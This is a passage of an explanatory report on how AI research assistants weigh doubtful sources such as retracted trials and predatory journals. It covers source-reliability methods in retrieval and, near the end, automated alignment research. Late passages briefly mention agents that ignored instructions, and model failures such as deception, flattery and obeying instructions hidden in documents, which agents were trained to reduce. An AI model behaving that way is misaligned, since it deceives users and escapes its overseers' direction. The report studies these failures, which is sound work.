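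Prestige does not bring $r$ close to 100% either. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate by the anaesthetist John Carlisle that 26% of the randomised trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* were problematic. If the editors had caught three-quarters of those and rejected no sound trials, about 8% of the trials they published would still be problematic. If "problematic" meant worthless, a positive trial in the journal would have a likelihood ratio of about 7 instead of 16. Some problematic trials still contain usable data, so 7 is probably too low, but few journals screen as carefully as this example assumes. As earlier sections described, fabricated references and suspected paper-mill products turn up even in influential journals.

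Sound work also ends up in bad journals. *Why are predatory journals still winning?*, by Santos, Saragiotto and colleagues, describes a study of why researchers chose such journals. Some had been rejected elsewhere, which is mild evidence against their papers. Others needed a publication for a degree, followed a colleague's recommendation or recognised the journal's name. Researchers with little money or guidance are especially vulnerable to these journals. The paper also cites a Canadian study in which 12% of applicants to a plastic surgery training programme had published in predatory journals.

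Researchers in richer countries also publish in predatory journals. *A survey on predatory publications* (2017) summarises Moher's study for EASE, an association of science editors. Most of the articles came from India, but more than half of the corresponding authors worked in high- and upper-middle-income countries. Only 17% of the articles named a funder, most often the US National Institutes of Health. Funding from a respected agency makes fabrication less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a sound study.

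If researchers in some regions publish more often in predatory journals, an assistant that marked down every paper from those journals would also lose more of the evidence about those regions' patients and local conditions. Rice and colleagues similarly argue that leaving out such papers adds to the bias caused by where and whether studies get published.

Predatory journals mainly fail to provide a check by competent readers. In 2014 one such journal accepted a joke manuscript that repeated a single rude sentence throughout, and asked for $150, so acceptance there is no evidence that a paper is sound. But a reader can do some of the missing checking, and the venue then matters less. UNB Libraries' *Predatory Journals and Article Retractions in Knowledge Synthesis* advises reviewers that their own appraisal may be enough to clear a paper, particularly if they also include other work without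 peer review, such as preprints.

Suppose the assistant in the invented example checks the paper's numbers for contradictions, and 95% of real papers pass this check but only 30% of worthless ones do. If the paper passes, the probability that it is real rises from 64% to 85% and its likelihood ratio from 2.4 to 4.6, which restores most of the weight it lost because of its bad venue.

### What systematic reviewers do

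People who write systematic reviews have dealt with doubtful papers for years. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question and assesses them by fixed rules. It often combines their results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of the effects they report.

*Should I include studies from "predatory" journals in a systematic review?* (Munn, Barker and colleagues, 2021) gives interim guidance for JBI, an organisation that develops methods for systematic reviews. It suggests that reviewers could exclude all studies from suspected predatory journals, examine the results forensically, limit the search strictly, or test how much these studies affect the conclusion. Cochrane, the best-known publisher of systematic reviews in medicine, is firmer. Santos and colleagues report that its handbook recommends against excluding a study solely because of its journal.

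Cochrane is much stricter when the doubt concerns the study itself. A problematic study, one whose data or findings are seriously in question, should not contribute results to a review, according to Cochrane Canada's *Why systematic reviewers should lead the charge for research integrity*. Cochrane also requires reviewers to exclude retracted studies, whatever the reason for the retraction, because publishers may leave reasons out of a notice, for instance on legal grounds.

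UNB Libraries would let reviewers keep some retracted studies, depending on the reason for the retraction. Cochrane's rule seems better for plagiarism. If somebody copied a correct result, the original is still available, and including both would count the same evidence twice. The argument for keeping a study is stronger when a journal retracted it over a dispute about authorship or permission to use data, because there may be no other copy of the evidence. An assistant could mention such a study separately and explain why the journal retracted it.

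To find problematic trials that no journal has retracted, reviewers can use INSPECT-SR, a checklist that Wilkinson and colleagues developed from an initial list of 76 checks. More than 130 experts took part in each of two survey rounds, and meetings then settled on 21 checks in four groups:

- three on retractions and other notices, including notices about the same team's other studies;
- five on ethics approval, registration, recruitment and whether the methods were feasible;
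- two on copied text and manipulated figures;
- eleven on the results, such as impossible averages or contradictory numbers of patients.

None of the checks concerns the journal, and several are simple arithmetic. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. The check on the team's other studies is included because those studies may not be independent evidence, since a group that invented one trial may have invented others.

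After each of the four groups of checks, the reviewer records no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. The overall judgement should be at least as severe as the worst of these ratings. Reviewers exclude trials with serious concerns and run the analysis with and without those that raise some concerns.

In user tests, people took a median of 45 minutes to apply the checklist to each trial. At that rate, a review of 71 trials would need about 53 hours, or twice that if two people assess each trial, as Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. Of 40 testers, 37 found their own judgements reasonable, but nobody knows the checklist's error rates, and they would be hard to measure. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against judging its accuracy by whether trials were retracted, because journals leave many bad trials unretracted.

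### What changes when retracted trials go

Whether a doubtful paper deserves this much effort depends on how much it affects the conclusion. The nausea review was one of 847 that Xu and colleagues found to have pooled at least one retracted trial. The team reproduced 3,902 meta-analyses from these reviews, removed the retracted trials and calculated the results again:

| Change after removal | Share of meta-analyses |
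|---|---|
| Direction of the effect reversed | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance gained or lost | 16.0% |
| Direction or significance changed | 20.6% |
| Size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

About four in five meta-analyses kept both their direction and their significance without the retracted trials. Typically, only one trial in a meta-analysis had been retracted. Small meta-analyses were more fragile, and the odds of a reversal were 2.6 times as high with ten studies as with twenty or more. An assistant's report often rests on only a few papers per claim, so its conclusions are probably fragile too.

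These percentages measure how much the results depended on the retracted trials, which is not quite the same as how much the trials misled people. Removing a sound trial would sometimes change a result too, especially its significance, because less data means more uncertainty. Xu and colleagues did not remove sound trials for comparison. In about 5% of the meta-analyses they found, every trial had been retracted. They treated these as a special case of a changed result, so some of the reversals may be meta-analyses with no trials left.

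The reason for retraction made little difference. The direction reversed in 8.5% of meta-analyses when the retracted trials had known data problems, and in 8.0% when they did not.

A published review can also be out of date without readers being able to tell from its journal. Of the 847 reviews, 38% appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. An assistant that cites a meta-analysis should therefore check the status of both the meta-analysis and its trials.

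### Four policies

An assistant that finds a doubtful paper can exclude it, give it less weight, include it with a warning, or work out the answer with and without it. Suppose three sound trials of a painkiller find no effect, and a doubtful fourth trial of the same size finds that the drug lowers pain by 4 points on a ten-point scale.

| Policy | Average effect reported |
|---|---|
| Exclude | 0 points |
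| Give half weight | 0.57 points |
| Include with a warning | 1.0 points, with a note about the fourth trial |
| Analyse with and without | 1.0 points with the trial, 0 without |

**Exclude.** This works best when $r$ is very low and other evidence is available. At $r = 0.1$ the likelihood ratio is only 1.1, so leaving the paper out loses almost no information and removes the risk that a later step treats it as reliable. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, reviews suggested that the drug ivermectin greatly reduced deaths, partly on the basis of potentially problematic trials. Better trials later found little or no benefit. Excluding the doubtful trials from the start would have prevented false hope among readers.

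Santos and colleagues see a case for excluding everything in predatory journals because scientific integrity begins with editorial oversight, though they accept that some valid studies would be lost. The loss can be considerable. *Application of computer vision in assessing crop abiotic stress*, a review of image analysis for crops under stresses such as drought, excluded five of 26 papers because of their journals, before assessing the methods of the other 21.

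Strict trustworthiness screens remove even more. Weeks, Cuthbert and Alfirevic applied one to 18 Cochrane reviews and removed 95 of 375 studies (*Trustworthiness assessment as an inclusion criterion for systematic reviews*, 2023). Six of the reviews needed updating because their conclusions or implications changed in important ways. Weibel, Popp and colleagues used a screen that excluded over 40% of the studies in one review update (*Identifying and managing problematic trials*, 2023). Their criteria include registering a trial in advance, which some honest researchers fail to do, so the excluded studies can't all have been fake. They put studies with open questions on hold until somebody could answer those questions. An assistant could do the same with a paper it has no time to check.

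**Giving a doubtful paper less weight** is closest to the Bayesian model, and it suits an assistant that has to reach one overall judgement from many independent papers of varying reliability. A paper at $r = 0.9$ then counts for more than one at $r = 0.5$, but both still count.

A fixed weight works badly for averages. The average is 1.0 points if the fourth trial is real and 0 if it is fake, so the 0.57 in the table matches neither case. Even at half weight, a fabricated number moves the average in the wrong direction. A fixed weight also ignores the evidence the other three trials provide about the fourth. A real trial would probably have agreed with them, so the fourth trial's disagreement should lower $r$ further.

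An assistant can include a doubtful paper with a warning. This is most useful when the paper is the only evidence on a question, such as whether a treatment works for a very rare disease. If the assistant left the paper out, its user might conclude that nobody had tried the treatment. Santos and colleagues suggest labelling doubtful papers "possibly unreliable source" instead of excluding them, and ask reviewers to report how the labelled studies affect the outcome.

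Without that last step, a reader who sees a warning learns that one of four trials is suspect but has to work out that the whole effect comes from it. Warnings can also fail to reach the answer or have too little effect on a model, as earlier sections described.

**Analysing the evidence with and without the doubtful papers** works best when several papers bear on a claim and some are sound. Rice and Skidmore faced this situation in a review of psychosocial treatments for people receiving medication for opioid addiction. Four of its 71 trials were in potentially predatory journals. All four also had a high risk of bias, so an ordinary appraisal of their methods would have raised concerns anyway. The reviewers kept the trials, repeated the analysis without them and found no difference, so they didn't have to decide whether the four trials were real.

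The method gives no answer if all the papers are doubtful. It can also mislead if the assistant removes papers one at a time. When five papers from the same paper mill agree, removing any one leaves four that support the same conclusion, so the result looks robust. The assistant has to remove all five together.

If the two answers differ, somebody still has to choose between them. When Cochrane developed rules for reviews that contain retracted studies, it found no agreement on how much influence is too much. Some people would retract a review if 15% of its data came from a retracted study, others only above 50%, and others hardly ever. Cochrane now decides case by case.

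For most claims, the best default is to compare the answer with and without the doubtful papers, because this shows whether the doubt matters before anyone spends time estimating $r$. It is better to exclude papers that have been retracted or contain impossible data, and to add a warning when there is nothing else to cite. In medicine the extra work should usually be modest, because *A descriptive study found low prevalence of presumed predatory publications* flagged only 75 of 6,965 citations in 321 Cochrane reviews, or about 1.1%.

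### Why a quality score can mislead

If an assistant weights each paper by a score out of ten, points for good features can cancel out a fatal fault. A fabricated trial with a clear methods section, a sample-size calculation and an ethics statement might score nine, losing only one point for impossible data. A small honest trial with a clumsy write-up might score six. INSPECT-SR avoids this by making the overall level of concern at least as high as the level for the worst group of checks.

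Scores also tend to count one fault several times. Suppose a paper has spelling mistakes, a missing ethics statement and a garbled table, each three times as likely in a worthless paper as in a real one. If the signs were independent, together they would be 27 times as likely in a worthless paper, and $r$ would fall from 90% to 25%. If all three appeared because the journal had no editor, they would amount to a single sign and $r$ would fall only to 75%, but a checklist that adds up points would give the paper the same score in both cases.

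A score of seven out of ten does not mean a 70% chance that the study is real. A single score also cannot describe the reliability of every claim in a paper, since a trial may measure blood pressure carefully but describe earlier research badly.

Probabilities are easier to check than verbal ratings. Researchers can test whether papers given a 70% chance of being right are right 70% of the time, whereas two reviewers may mean different things by "some concerns". An assistant could keep this advantage by estimating a probability for each important claim and listing the evidence behind it, instead of adding up points for the paper as a whole.

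### When a doubtful paper is still useful

The source matters much less if the reader can check the result directly. The validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on who wrote it or where it appeared. If a proof-checking program accepts the proof, the author's honesty no longer matters, though the reader still has to confirm that the program checked the same statement that appears in the paper. In the model, checking makes $q$ tiny, because a worthless paper almost never contains a proof that passes.

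Running a paper's code can show that an algorithm sorts a list correctly or finds a shorter route than its rivals. But if the code analyses data that came with the paper, getting the same numbers shows only that the calculation matches the data, which may be invented. Running the code on new data would be a better test.

Bovens and Hartmann describe a related method, which is to try an unreliable instrument on cases with known answers. An archaeologist could test a dating technique on objects with dates carved into them. An assistant could likewise compare some of a paper's results with well-established values, such as a compound's melting point. Agreement also raises $r$ for the paper's new results, but less than it seems to, because anyone inventing a paper could have looked up the same values.

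A doubtful paper can also provide a lead. It may mention a dataset, propose an explanation that others can test, or cite a sound study that the assistant's search missed. A report of a serious side effect may deserve a follow-up search even at a likelihood ratio of 1.8, because a search takes little effort and missing a real danger could hurt people. The assistant can cite any better evidence it finds. If it finds none, it should not present the side effect as established.

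## Which designs make an assistant discount weak sources?

An assistant can discount a doubtful paper only if its model receives some sign that the paper is doubtful and acts on it. Developers can supply that sign, or remove the paper, at any step from choosing the index to wording the citation.

### Restricting the index

The simplest design keeps weak papers out of the search. Elsevier's Scopus AI compares a question only with abstracts in the Scopus database, and only those published since 2003, according to *Scopus AI-Enabled Features (Scopus AI, Semantic Search, AI Query Builder)*. Scopus accepts about a quarter of the journals and other series suggested to it each year. Scopus AI also appears to remove retracted papers before it writes an answer, and Tay recommends that other tools do the same by default.

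Elicit has a much wider index and leaves the filtering to its users. It says it searches more than 138 million papers from Semantic Scholar, PubMed and OpenAlex, including preprints. Users can move a "journal quality" slider from all papers to the top quarter of ranked journals. According to Elicit's *Filter by journal quality*, the ranking measures a journal's prestige by the citations it receives. The default setting includes unranked journals, so users who don't move the slider get no filtering by venue. Elicit also describes filters for study type, year and number of citations, but none for retractions or predatory journals.

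Consensus searches Semantic Scholar's database, and its developers say in *Consensus* that it assesses the quality of evidence. When the MSK librarians looked up the retracted breast cancer paper, Consensus returned it without a warning, though it linked to the publisher's page, where a reader would see the retraction banner. In Tay's test, scite's assistant gave no warning either.

### Looking up papers and journals

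A program can check a paper's DOI against a list of retractions, such as Retraction Watch's free downloadable database, without involving the language model. The program extracts the DOI from each search result, looks it up and adds the paper's retraction status to its record. Tay suggests doing this for uploaded PDFs too, which would catch old copies that carry no retraction notice.

This check is far more dependable than a model's memory. Gracia found that OpenAlex marks nearly all retracted papers correctly. By contrast, *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers.

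Titles are less reliable than DOIs for identifying papers. Gracia matched retracted papers to a text collection by title and year, using only unique titles of at least 30 characters, and 145 of 150 checked matches were right. At that error rate, an assistant would attach about one in thirty retraction labels to the wrong document. Journal names are even less reliable, as the mix-ups in Florath's arXiv study showed. An assistant should compare the ISSN and publisher registered for the article's DOI with those on the journal list, and treat a mismatch as unresolved.

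Journal-level retraction data is also easy to misuse. In Florath's data, 13% of cited references were to venues that had retracted at least one article, but having done so is weak evidence about any of them. Aletheia-Probe rates a venue's risk by its share of retracted articles, but uses the raw number of retractions if it doesn't know how many articles the venue has published. This raised the risk ratings of *Nature* and the *BMJ* simply because they are large.

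A paper's citations of retracted work are somewhat more informative. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) studied 10.5 million biomedical papers and found that those citing an already retracted paper had about three times the odds of later retraction, compared with others from the same journal and year. If one paper in 1,000 is eventually retracted, such a citation raises the chance to only about three in 1,000. An assistant could use these citations to choose which papers to examine first, but not to reject any.

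*Aletheia-Probe* (Florath, 2026) describes a journal lookup that reports each list's answer and any conflicts between them. It returns "unknown" if the evidence is too thin, and the assistant must not read that as "bad". In the arXiv study, 73% of citations to venues in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, had no confident "legitimate" verdict. Adding the archive as a source would have moved 66,144 references from "unknown" to "legitimate".

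*Dead Science Walking* proposes a simple score for how well an assistant handles retractions:

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\text{citations that support a claim}}$$

A report scores 0.95 if two of its 40 supporting citations are to retracted papers and carry no warning. Retracted papers are rare in most fields, so an assistant that never checks for them would usually score close to 1. The score is more useful on contested or fraud-prone questions, where such papers are common.

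### Telling the model to reject weak venues

Developers can also write the rule into the prompt. In *Atlas*, Kodali, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a prompt for finding and completing bibliographic references. They told the model to rely on databases such as Crossref, PubMed and arXiv, to cross-check titles, authors and DOIs, and to reject "unreliable sources such as blogs or predatory journals". They also told it to answer "Couldn't verify" if it found nothing.

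With this prompt, 10 of 12 references with DOIs matched Crossref's records, compared with 6 of 13 for an ordinary prompt. With so few references, the gap could be due to chance. The scoring is also puzzling, because a program that took its data directly from Crossref got none of 18 right. Formatting differences may have counted as errors.

Kodali and colleagues did not measure whether the model rejected predatory journals. The approved databases would not have excluded these journals. Florath cites a study that found 5,145 journals from Beall's list in Crossref, where a DOI shows only that a publisher deposited a record, not that the paper was peer reviewed. The model would have had to identify predatory journals itself, which chatbots did poorly in earlier tests. A better prompt would include the result of a journal lookup and instructions for using it. Even then, the model might ignore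 the instructions, as some of Zhu and colleagues' agents did.

### Weighting passages by type of source

Instead of removing weak sources, a search can rank them lower. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type:

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity} \times \lambda(\text{source type})$$

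One design multiplies each source's similarity score by a hand-set weight $\lambda$, which is 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government documents, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.60 then scores 0.57 and outranks a blog post with a similarity of 0.90, which scores 0.45.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their label-based penalty on ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of which were deliberately misleading. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of misleading ones fell only from 32% to 28%, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 places, and it rose for two of the questions. This was an easy test because the misleading documents all carried honest labels as AI-generated or user-generated text. The researchers note that a false label would bypass the penalty entirely. A paper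 in a predatory journal has a false label by default, because the journal calls itself peer-reviewed.

Medical systems use finer categories. *M-Eval* (2025) first scores a paper by study type, giving 7 to a systematic review or meta-analysis and 6 to a randomised trial. It then adds up to one point for recency and lets a language model apply a penalty. Unless the model applies one, a newly published meta-analysis from a paper mill gets the highest possible score. *META-RAG* (2025) also checks how far studies disagree and whether their results apply to the patient. These checks could expose an outlier even if its study type ranks highly.

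### Estimating reliability from agreement

A system can also use each source's answers to estimate that source's reliability. The idea comes from crowdsourcing, where researchers combine labels from many workers of unknown skill. In 2014 Li and Yu published a method that repeatedly estimates the right labels and each worker's accuracy. By 2024 several groups were trying to protect retrieval-augmented generation from false documents. Some took a majority vote among documents, which fails if most are wrong. Others marked sources as high or low credibility in the prompt, or reduced the model's attention to doubtful documents.

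Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, adapted Li and Yu's method. Their system, RA-RAG, works as follows:

1. It asks each of $N$ sources a set of factual questions, using only that source's documents. If the documents don't support an answer, it records "I don't know".
2. It gives every source a weight of 1 and, for each question, picks the answer with the largest total weight.
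3. It estimates each source's reliability $w$ as the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out "I don't know".
4. It sets the source's new weight to $v = Nw - 1$ and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

With $N$ equally likely answers, a source that guesses is right $1/N$ of the time, so its weight is zero. A source that does worse gets a negative weight.

One of Hwang and colleagues' examples asks when a television series returned for its eighth season. Of six sources, three didn't know, two with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 gave November 2018, and one at 0.89 gave November 2017. A majority vote picks 2018. The weighted vote is

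$$(6 \times 0.26 - 1) + (6 \times 0.32 - 1) = 1.48 \quad \text{against} \quad 6 \times 0.89 - 1 = 4.34,$$

so RA-RAG correctly answers 2017.

To save time, RA-RAG consults only the four most reliable sources with relevant information. With 1,000 simulated sources, this cut the text the model had to process by 99%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. In another simulation, with nine sources, majority voting became much less accurate when more than four sources were mostly false, while RA-RAG still performed well. Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a social media account by checking their claims against news reports. The estimates were 18%, 54% and 66%, close to the fact-checked figures of 17%, 61% and 74%.

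News claims suit this method because many outlets report the same event. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics offer few sources for comparison, and a new scientific result may have none. The weights also go out of date if a source suddenly deteriorates, as a journal might after a sale.

Paper mills are a more serious problem, because the first vote counts every source equally. If six journals print the same mill's result and two print sound studies that contradict it, the mill's result wins the vote and those six journals gain weight. The sources in the simulations that were mostly false probably disagreed with each other more than a mill's papers would. Grouping related papers before the vote, as the previous section recommended, would reduce the risk.

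Newer methods rate the reliability of parts of a document or use more of the links between documents. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, object that one score for a whole document hides a false statement among true ones. Their system splits documents into short facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and a language model rates each fact's credibility. It outperformed earlier methods on three question sets with added misinformation. But if the model judges credibility from its own knowledge, it may reject a surprising true result and accept a plausible false one, an objection Hwang and colleagues had raised to an earlier method. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instead spreads trust between documents that agree and takes account of contradictions. Its tests used artificial contradictions,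 so they don't show how it would handle a real dispute between research groups.

### Agents that score sources and record disagreements

A deep research agent can respond to a weak source by searching for a better one. Zhao, Long and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTrace*, built an agent that does this. A small language model reads each page and gives it separate scores from 1 to 5 for relevance and credibility, following a checklist that librarians use. The scores for a search determine what the agent does next:

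| Search result | Next step |
|---|---|
| Relevant and credible | Search further among similar sources |
| Relevant but not credible | Check the claim against authoritative sources |
| Not relevant, but surprising | Follow the new lead |
| Not relevant or surprising | Try other keywords or another language |
| Blocked | Try another type of source |

VeriTrace also compares each new finding with the evidence it already has. It lists contradictions without deleting the earlier evidence, and a growing list can prompt it to revise its plan. A separate store holds word-for-word quotes with their web addresses. The writing model receives two to five of these records for each point it makes, so it can work from the original wording.

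On a benchmark of 100 research questions, VeriTrace's reports scored 52.6 overall, compared with 50.8 for the best rival running on the same language model. Zhao, Long and colleagues also tested the agent without the signal that combines relevance, credibility, access and surprise. Without it, the agent made 22% more searches, finished only 86 of the 100 reports in time and scored about two points lower. They did not remove the credibility score alone, so its contribution is unknown.

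VeriTrace did less well on citations. Its citation accuracy was 68% with one language model and 73% with a stronger one, while Google's agent and the open-source WebWeaver both reached 78%. The systems ran on different models, so the comparison is rough. The benchmark also doesn't test whether agents recognise retracted papers or predatory journals. If the small reading model misclassified a predatory paper as credible, VeriTrace would search further among similar sources, which might make the error worse.

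### Linking each claim to its evidence

Because no automatic score is fully reliable, a reader needs a quick way to check the result. *SQuAI* (2025), a question-answering system covering 2.3 million papers, shows the supporting text alongside each citation. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose going further and storing a graph that connects every claim to its sources through the reasoning steps in between. Each connection has a label such as "supports" or "contradicts". They suggest four measures:

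- the share of claims that a reader can trace back to a source;
- the share of citations whose source really supports the claim;
- the share of contradictions between sources that the report mentions;
- the time an expert needs to verify a claim.

Rasheed and colleagues give an example of a report with three claims and four sources. Without the graph, a reader can trace one of the three claims, one of the four citations supports its claim, and the report mentions neither of two contradictions. With the graph, a reader can trace every claim, every citation supports its claim, and the report mentions both contradictions. The example is only an illustration, and they present no measurements from a working assistant.

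They expect objections about cost and delay, and reply that automatic checks on a graph take milliseconds per claim. That may be true of following links, but someone or something must first decide whether a source supports a claim. The language model that Hirsch and colleagues used for this often disagreed with human annotators, so the graph would contain many wrong labels, though it would still show a reader which passage to check.

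Linking a claim to its source correctly also doesn't make the source reliable. A report that accurately cites a fabricated trial would get full marks for tracing and support. Rasheed and colleagues also want the graph to record each source's reliability, but none of their four measures covers it. An assistant would need to add its retraction and journal lookup results to every source in the graph.

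### What an informative citation looks like

The review of nausea treatments described earlier shows how much a source's status can matter. An assistant that ignored it might write:

> Droperidol causes 36% more nausea than granisetron, according to a 2006 review of 19 trials.

With the status included, the same claim becomes:

A 2006 review of 19 trials found 36% more nausea with droperidol than with granisetron. Journals have since retracted 16 of those trials, and the remaining three show no clear difference.

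The second version gives the reason for doubt and its effect on the conclusion, which a label such as "low-quality source" would not. The assistant has to look up both the review and the trials in it to write this version. It should also store the date of the lookup, since a journal may retract another trial later.

An assistant should give the same kind of detail about a doubtful journal. For example, it could write that the only trial of a supplement appeared in a journal that DOAJ had removed for poor practice. If no list or index includes the journal, the assistant should say so rather than call it predatory.

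Tay recommends that an ordinary program, not the language model, mark retracted papers in the text of the answer, so that the model can't omit or soften the warning. The mark belongs next to the claim because many readers never open the reference list.

Averages across a group of papers are less useful. Singapore Management University Libraries describes how Consensus groups papers by their answer to a question and shows each group's average age, journal rank and citation count. In one example, 16 papers answered "yes", and three of them were randomised trials. A reader can see that most of the evidence is weaker than a trial, but an average journal rank could hide one retracted paper among 15 sound ones.

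### What filters cost

A narrower index loses sound papers along with bad ones. Elicit puts OpenAlex at 243 million papers and Scopus at 65 million. Some of the extra papers are surely junk, but not all. Elicit also cites a 2025 study of 1,249 papers used in clinical guidelines. OpenAlex contained 98.6% of them and missed no high-quality papers, while PubMed contained 93.0% and missed nine high-quality papers. Elicit has an interest in this comparison because it searches OpenAlex, though it also searches PubMed. A narrow index might miss more on questions outside medicine or ones that no guideline covers.

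Discounting unknown sources also affects some legitimate journals more than others. In *Aletheia-Probe*, Florath warns that legitimate journals in languages such as Portuguese, Arabic or Indonesian will often come back as "unknown", because the main lists favour English-language and Western publications. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave unknown sources a weight of 0.35 and blogs 0.50. With those weights, a regional medical journal with incomplete records would rank below a blog post on the same subject.

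Citation filters also put new work at a disadvantage. A minimum of 100 citations removes almost every paper from the past year, and a new journal can't rank highly until other journals have cited it. Restricting a search to ranked journals would also exclude preprints, which contain much of the latest work in fast-moving fields. An assistant could avoid some of this harm by searching the wide index first and applying strict checks only to papers that affect its conclusion.

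Authors and publishers will also adapt to any filter that assistants use widely. Aletheia-Probe treats more than 1,000 papers a year as a possible sign of mass production, and missing abstracts, funding details or author identifiers as signs of poor editing. A dishonest publisher can read these rules in the open-source code, split one journal into two and fill in the missing fields. A paper mill can call its product a systematic review to get a higher score. Keeping the rules secret would slow this down, but then honest journals couldn't find out why an assistant had marked them down. Developers can instead rely more on evidence that authors can't easily change, such as retraction notices, a DOI's registration date, and whether an independent team got the same result.

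## What does this mean for AI systems that do alignment research?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. In automated alignment research, AI agents do part of this work. They read the literature, propose a method, run experiments and write up the results. A bad paper can do more harm here than in a literature summary, because an agent may work for days on a method based on it, and a company may use the result to train its next model.

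Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* explains that people want such agents because making very capable AI safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. Carlsmith is aiming for automated research at least as good as that of top human experts.

### How far has it come?

Anthropic has reported two large experiments. In the earlier one, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for humans supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers tuned earlier methods for seven days and reached 0.23.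 The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

One of the agents' other leading methods had scored 0.78. When the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved performance by half a point, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

The second experiment, from August 2026, covered ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods that reduce each failure in small open models. The agents succeeded on all ten, and the gains held on benchmarks they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of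 the gap to a perfect score and human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favors the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after a test.

In both experiments, a program could calculate how well a method worked. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) calls such work empirical and distinguishes it from conceptual research, which is about what to aim for and how to measure it, and from directly making a particular system more aligned. It also notes that empirical alignment research needs much the same skills as research on making AI more capable, so progress in automating one suggests progress in the other.

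The best outside evidence on capabilities research comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that it tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimate of how much faster the models were improving ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

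Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. None of this measures how much faster alignment research has become.

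### Where alignment research appears

A filter that accepted only peer-reviewed journals would remove every source cited so far in this section. Anthropic published both experiments on its own websites, and METR published its assessment on its own site. Cotton-Barratt's essay is on the site of Forethought, a research organisation, and Carlsmith's is in a Substack newsletter. The same filter would accept a study of chatbot honesty published in a poultry science journal, even if no reviewer understood chatbots.

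Admitting conferences would help, because machine learning researchers publish most of their reviewed work there. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to find 2,874 papers on AI safety and another 609 that mixed safety with ethics, together about 3.4% of the total. Their safety category is broader than alignment, since it includes topics such as robustness. The 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences were not yet available.

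These figures don't show what share of alignment research appears at conferences, because Roytburg and Miller left out preprints. They did this partly because authors often post a paper to arXiv while waiting for a conference's decision, and counting both versions would count the paper twice. A document that looks like an unreviewed preprint may have passed review since, so an assistant should look for a later version before describing the paper as unreviewed.

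Chen and colleagues reproduce one of the human researchers' proposals, which shows a little of what people in the field read. The proposal's related work section cites nine earlier papers, all by arXiv identifier. An agent's entry in the project's literature survey cites two arXiv preprints and a post by the company Thinking Machines Lab. These are only two examples, but an agent without access to preprints would have lost every source in both except the company post.

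Company reports often come from people who work for the company whose product they are testing, a weakness that lists of journals don't cover. An assistant can ask whether the team released its code, as Wen and colleagues did, whether it tested the final method on data it had not used to choose that method, and whether anyone outside the company has obtained the same result. These questions are more useful than asking where the report appeared. METR's assessment does well on independence but poorly on openness, since Anthropic could redact the evidence.

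### Building on a false result

In Chen and colleagues' system, four "librarian" agents first search the web and write a shared survey of methods. Each entry explains the idea behind a method, when it should work and how to reproduce it. Five research agents then read the survey, propose methods and test them for up to 48 hours.

What the agents read seems to matter. In a test on flattery, they closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score with the survey and 20.7% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so part of the difference may be chance.

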